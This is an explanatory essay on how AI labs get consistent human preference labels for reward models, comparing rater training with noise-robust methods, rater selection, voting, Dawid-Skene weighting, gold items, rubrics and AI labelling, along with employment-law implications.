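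Studies that checked labels against experts' judgments are mixed on how well agreement among raters indicates accuracy. In *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025), crowdworkers sorted comments about software, and their accuracy usually fell as fewer of them agreed. But in one phase, they were wrong about 15% of the time even when all six chose the same category.

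Raters can also be fairly accurate as a group even when their agreement is low. The six raters in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on German-language TikTok, had an average kappa of only 0.47 with each other. An independent expert then labelled 120 of the items without seeing their answers, and matched the majority label on 88.3% of them and on 96.3% of those where the raters had been unanimous. Individual raters were making different mistakes, which largely cancelled out in the majority. If training had taught them all the same misreading of the rules, their kappa would have gone up and the majority labels would have been less accurate.

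*Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that preference labels often have no correct answer, so for many of them no expert can settle which label is right. Nobody can prove, for example, that the user with the unreliable brother needed a firm answer more than a balanced one. A lab can still check whether raters are applying the standard it intended, which is a narrower kind of accuracy.

Agreement among language models is hard to interpret for the same reason. In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 preference comparisons, while different models agreed with each other on more than 90%. The higher rate doesn't show whether the models applied the instructions more faithfully or picked up the same biases from similar training data.

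Calibration carries a risk, because raters who discuss hard cases can develop a shared interpretation that never makes it into the written rules. Nakamura and colleagues avoided such discussions partly for this reason. A team of raters might agree during a call that "direct" means "under 100 words", apply this consistently for months and get very high agreement scores. New raters, or another vendor using the same guideline, would label differently, and the lab might wrongly conclude that they were careless.

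A lab can guard against this by comparing raters with people who were not on the call. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven raters labelled a set of chatbot responses, attended a workshop to resolve their disagreements and then labelled again. For each round, the researchers compared the raters' labels with each other and with labels from three experts. If the raters had moved closer together but no closer to the experts, the workshop would have taught them only to agree.

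## Getting consistent labels without supervising raters

A company that wants to avoid training and correcting its raters can let them work as they like and deal with errors in the labels they submit. It can buy more labels, drop weak raters, combine labels by vote or have a language model do part of the work. With most of these methods, the company evaluates only the finished label. The IRS treats that kind of evaluation as compatible with either employee or contractor status, so these methods add little evidence of employment. How well they work depends mostly on whether raters' mistakes are random or shared.

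### What random mistakes cost

Suppose a share $p$ of raters would prefer response A if everyone applied the guideline correctly, and each label has a chance $e$ of coming out reversed because a rater is tired or guesses. The share of recorded labels that favour A is then

$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

If 90% of labels should favour A but random mistakes flip a quarter of them, only 70% of the recorded labels favour A, and the gap between the two fitted rewards falls from 2.2 to about 0.85. A still scores higher, as it would at any flip rate below a half, so a company can make up for random mistakes by collecting more labels.

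The agreement rate gives a rough idea of how many more labels are needed. If two raters are each right with probability $a$ and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. Agreement of 63% therefore implies that each is right about 76% of the time, and agreement of 77% implies about 87%. If $e = 1-a$ is the error rate, errors shrink any difference in the true preference by a factor of $1-2e$, and the number of labels needed to measure it equally well grows with the inverse square of that factor. When opinion is close to evenly split, raters who agree 63% of the time must supply about twice as many labels as those who agree 77% of the time to give the same information.

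These figures are only illustrative. The two rates come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's projects, which aren't directly comparable, and the formula assumes that both people are equally accurate and that every comparison has a right answer.

Even so, buying more labels looks more expensive than training raters. In the earlier hypothetical project with 1,000 raters, doubling the labels would cost another $23.4 million in wages. Employing the same raters and paying for 36 hours of training each would add about $2.95 million, or 13%, before insurance, benefits and the cost of running the sessions. By the formula, that would pay for itself with a small increase in agreement, from 63% to just under 65%. Nobody has measured whether training achieves this for preference labels.

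### What noisy labels do to a reward model

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much corrupted labels harm a reward model. They started with a dataset in which raters had recorded which response was better and by how much, on a seven-step scale with a tie in the middle. They altered some of the labels, trained a reward model on the result, and measured how often it picked the better response on a benchmark called RewardBench, where guessing gets about 50%.

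| Share of labels altered | Replaced with a random rating | Moved one step up or down |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 84.6% |

A random rating still favours the right response three times in seven, so replacing half the labels with random ratings leaves only about 21% of them pointing the wrong way. That is close to the flip rate implied by 63% agreement, and replacing a quarter is close to the rate implied by 77%. Raising agreement from 63% to 77% is therefore worth very roughly five points on this test, and less than three on a second benchmark. With half the labels replaced, accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 72.8% to 63.6%, while accuracy on safety questions barely changed.

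Moving labels one step up or down at random did almost no harm, even when the researchers moved all of them. So a company needn't worry much if one rater writes "better" where another would write "slightly better". But random errors tend to cancel out, and the experiment did not test errors that all go the same way, such as a whole team overrating polite responses.

Real mistakes are also less evenly spread than these. *CleanRM* (2026) points out that a single flip rate is a simplification because noise differs from one comparison to the next. For example, some raters value emotional support more than others do. No one knows how noisy real data is, either. One team estimated that 25% of the labels in Anthropic's public dataset, HH-RLHF, are wrong, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the figure at 39%. That paper also argues that reinforcement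 learning amplifies a reward model's errors, because the policy learns to write whatever the reward model overrates.

Labs can make labels more consistent by discarding doubtful ones. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) found that a reward model trained on a cleaner subset of HH-RLHF can produce a better chatbot. Filtering happens after the raters have finished, so it involves no control over them, but it may discard sincere minority opinions.

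### Keeping the more accurate raters

A company can also make its labels much more consistent, without training anyone, by keeping only the more accurate raters. If half of a pool of raters are right 85% of the time and the other half 65%, two raters picked at random will agree on 62.5% of comparisons. If the company keeps only the better half, two raters will agree on 74.5%.

The lab first has to find out which raters are in the better half. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who reads some comparisons carefully and answers the rest at random. An expert who inspects the labels can't easily spot the random answers, because careful people also disagree about close comparisons. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, even an ideal expert would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater to tell a careful rater from a careless one.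 They point out that a company that can afford that many expert checks could have the experts do the rating instead.

They suggest showing raters some comparisons twice instead. A careful rater will usually give the same answer again, while random guesses match only half the time. A rater who answers 80% of comparisons carefully and consistently, and guesses on the rest, will match on about 90% of the repeats. In their calculations, this usually takes fewer checks than using an expert, especially when the comparisons are close.

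The repeat test detects carelessness but not misunderstanding. A rater who always picks the longer response will pass, as will one who misreads the guideline the same way both times. An expert might catch them, but choosing raters for their agreement with an expert or a researcher can skew the data. Casper and colleagues warn that OpenAI's selection of raters who agreed with its researchers produced "a clear selection effect". Both checks use only the labels, and neither requires the company to tell raters how to work.

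### Taking a vote

If three raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, and with five raters this rises to 83.7%. Majority voting makes sense for a test set, where every answer matters, but it is often a poor way to buy training data. By the measure used above, single labels on three different comparisons carry about one and a half times as much information as a majority vote of three on one comparison.

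Voting fails when raters make the same mistake. Suppose a guideline tells raters to mark down "medical advice". The lab means diagnoses and prescriptions, but every rater takes it to mean anything about health. A user asks how to soothe a mild sunburn. Response A suggests cool water and moisturiser, and response B says only to see a doctor. The raters choose B even though the lab wants A.

Suppose that 20 of 100 comparisons are about health, that raters all get those wrong except by accident, and that each rater also slips on a random 10% of all comparisons. A single rater gets about 74 right (72 of the other 80, plus two health comparisons by accident). A majority vote of three raters gets about 78 right. It corrects most of the slips on the other 80 comparisons, but it also removes most of the accidental right answers on health, leaving fewer than one. With a thousand raters, the total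 would approach 80 but not exceed it.

A calibration session could fix all 20 in a few minutes, because someone would ask why the lab preferred the moisturiser. A clearer sentence in the guideline could also fix them, but the lab has to discover the misreading first. It can't do that from the votes, since the raters agree on the health questions as often as on everything else.

Raters can also share mistakes that don't come from the guideline. Casper and colleagues note that raters asked to choose text that meets certain constraints may all come to prefer evasive answers, which are less likely to break a rule. They add that companies often pay by the item, which rewards taking shortcuts, and raters in a hurry may well take the same ones.

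### Weighting raters by their errors

A simple vote gives every rater equal weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. Its example was medical records, where a patient's "true" response may be unavailable.

The method starts from provisional answers, such as the majority's. It uses these to estimate how often each rater gives each label when the answer is, say, "harmful". It then recalculates the answers, trusting each rater according to those estimates, and repeats the two steps until the numbers settle. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the formulas. The probability that the answer to an item is $k$ is proportional to

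$$\pi_k \prod_m \theta_m(\text{label}_m \mid k)$$

where $\pi_k$ is how common answer $k$ is overall, and $\theta_m$ is the chance that rater $m$ would give the label they gave if $k$ were correct.

Suppose one response in five is harmful. A strict rater flags 90% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones, while two lax raters each flag 50% of harmful responses and 2% of harmless ones. If only the strict rater flags a response, a majority vote would label it harmless. The formula gives 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.045 for "harmful" and 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.038 for "harmless", so the response is slightly more likely to be harmful. The lax raters each miss half of the harmful responses, so their failure to flag this one is only weak evidence that it is harmless.

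In simulations for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), three raters labelled each item and missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. Majority voting recovered 79.4% of the right answers, while Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.1%. But two of the twelve simulated raters were wrong more often than right, which favoured Dawid and Skene's method because it can detect such raters. In a separate simulation without them, its advantage was only 3.0 to 3.5 points.

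The method assumes that, for a given true answer, raters make errors independently. With the sunburn question, it would treat the shared misreading as the truth and rate anyone who had understood the guideline as less reliable. A company can reduce this risk by starting from known answers, as *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) did when it used 400 human labels to anchor its estimates of how reliable two language models were. The method also sorts answers into fixed classes, and *AGORA* (2026) proves that if quality is continuous, the method may never beat a simple average, however much data it has.

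Legally, this may be the safest substitute of all. The company applies it to labels it already has, and raters need never know.

### Gold items and pay for accuracy

Detecting careless work doesn't stop it, so a company may also want to pay for accuracy. Liu, Wang and colleagues treat this as a principal-agent problem, the standard economic model for hiring someone whose effort is hidden. The rater chooses how much care to take, knowing that care is tiring and that the company will check only $n$ labels.

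A common scheme pays a bonus to anyone who passes enough checks. A careful rater who is almost certain to pass can relax a little and still expect the bonus, so raters' accuracy drifts down towards the pass mark. A proportional scheme pays a little more for every extra correct answer. The paper compares each scheme with an ideal in which the company could see the rater's effort directly. As checks increase, the company's shortfall from that ideal shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ under the pass/fail bonus and $1/n$ under proportional pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the shortfall by a little more than half under the first scheme and by three quarters under the second. These results come from a model of raters who dislike risk, not from measurements of real ones.

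In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude that the gold items used to check raters' work need to have answers that are certain and to look like ordinary items. They tested this with 90 people on Prolific, a site that recruits participants for online studies. Each person chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were gold items, and could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both gold items right. When the gold items looked like the other pairs, people who got both right scored 92.2% on the remaining seven, and people who missed at least one scored 81.1%. When the gold items contained an obvious instruction, such as to select Response 2, the gap was smaller (90.3% against 83.3%).

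Everyone in the experiment could earn the bonus, so the results show that disguised gold items identify careful raters but don't show whether the money made anyone more careful. The experiment also used pairs with fairly clear answers. Gold items generally have this problem, because raters need the guideline least when the answer is certain. A rater could pass every gold item and still not know what the lab wants when a response is correct but badly explained. A bonus also won't help a rater who has misread the guideline, since they will only apply the misreading more carefully.

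Gold items and accuracy pay both depend only on the finished label. Paying more for accuracy may even slightly help a company argue that its raters are contractors, as charging workers for bad work did in *Chao*.

### Asking smaller questions

Some disagreement comes from the question rather than the rater. Dai and colleagues found that raters agreed more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall preference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise recommends separate labels for each rule when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes raters for a model that handles images and text, who compared responses on a five-point scale, marked specific faults such as invented facts, and explained them.

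A rubric takes this further, and it can reveal a shared misreading that would not show up in a single preference. If every rater answers "yes" to "Does the response give medical advice?" about the moisturiser, the lab can see which words to fix. But more questions also give raters more chances to make mistakes. A rater who answers each of five questions correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets all five right only 59% of the time. The total score may still favour the better response, depending on how the lab weights the answers. There is little direct evidence that rubrics make raters of chatbot responses more consistent.

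A company can also get more information from each comparison by asking raters how much better the chosen response is. Afsharrad and colleagues trained two reward models on the same raters' comparisons. The model trained only on which response raters preferred made 433 errors on RewardBench, while the model also trained on how strongly they preferred it made 282.

Questions about the response, whether in a rubric or on a scale, still mostly concern the result.

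### Letting AI models label

As of 2026, a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). An AI label also raises no question of employment status, because no human rater produces it.

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested how much human labelling is still necessary. The language model GPT-4o first labelled every pair of responses using a short list of criteria. The researchers trained a reward model on those labels and looked for pairs where it was unsure or disagreed with the label it had learned from. They replaced the labels on some of these pairs with human ones, which they gave extra weight. They then retrained the model on these and the AI labels that seemed reliable.

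After several rounds, the reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF rose from 74.7% to 89.6%, using human labels for 6% of the data. On a set of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. Using the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs improved accuracy much less. With no human labels, accuracy stayed at around 75%.

However, the researchers altered some of the "human" labels in this experiment. They trained a reward model on the original labels and reversed those that conflicted with its scores, 25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summaries. They then used the resulting labels both as the human corrections and as the right answers. The results therefore assume raters who are more consistent than the real ones were, and a company that doesn't train its raters would lack that consistency.

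An AI judge compared responses from chatbots trained on each kind of HH-RLHF label with those of a baseline model. The chatbot trained on GPT-4o's labels alone won 49.2% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the raters' original labels, 55.7% for the altered human labels, and 58.1% for the mixture of AI and altered human labels. For summaries, GPT-4o's labels and the original human labels produced nearly equal win rates, 59.2% and 59.4%. Replacing untrained raters with a model would have lowered quality very little, at least as measured by another model. GPT-4o is also well behind current models, whose labels may need fewer corrections.

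Shared mistakes are most extreme with AI labels, because a hundred thousand labels from one model are closer to one rater's opinion repeated than to a hundred thousand votes. If the model misreads "medical advice", it does so throughout the data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that AI labels can have systematic unintended effects on the data, and argues that they will never fully replace human labels. Partly for this reason, *Skywork-Reward-V2* keeps people involved, feeding verified human labels back to the AI labellers in repeated rounds.

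AI models can also help human raters, but the timing of that help matters legally. If a model flags suspicious labels after a rater submits them, the lab is inspecting the result. The Seed1.5-VL project instead gave raters a reward-model ranking of the responses as a starting point. That probably saves time and raises agreement, though some of the agreement may come from raters deferring to the model. The ranking also guides raters while they work, and a rater's lawyer could compare it to a supervisor suggesting the answer.

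If Xu and colleagues' proportions hold up with real raters, the classification problem becomes much smaller. People would need to label only six per cent of HH-RLHF's 161,000 pairs, or fewer than 10,000. Ten raters who each compare 40 pairs a day would finish those in about five weeks, while the full set would take more than a year and a half. These would be the pairs the model found hard, where it matters most that raters read the guideline the same way. A lab could afford to employ ten people and train them as thoroughly as it liked.
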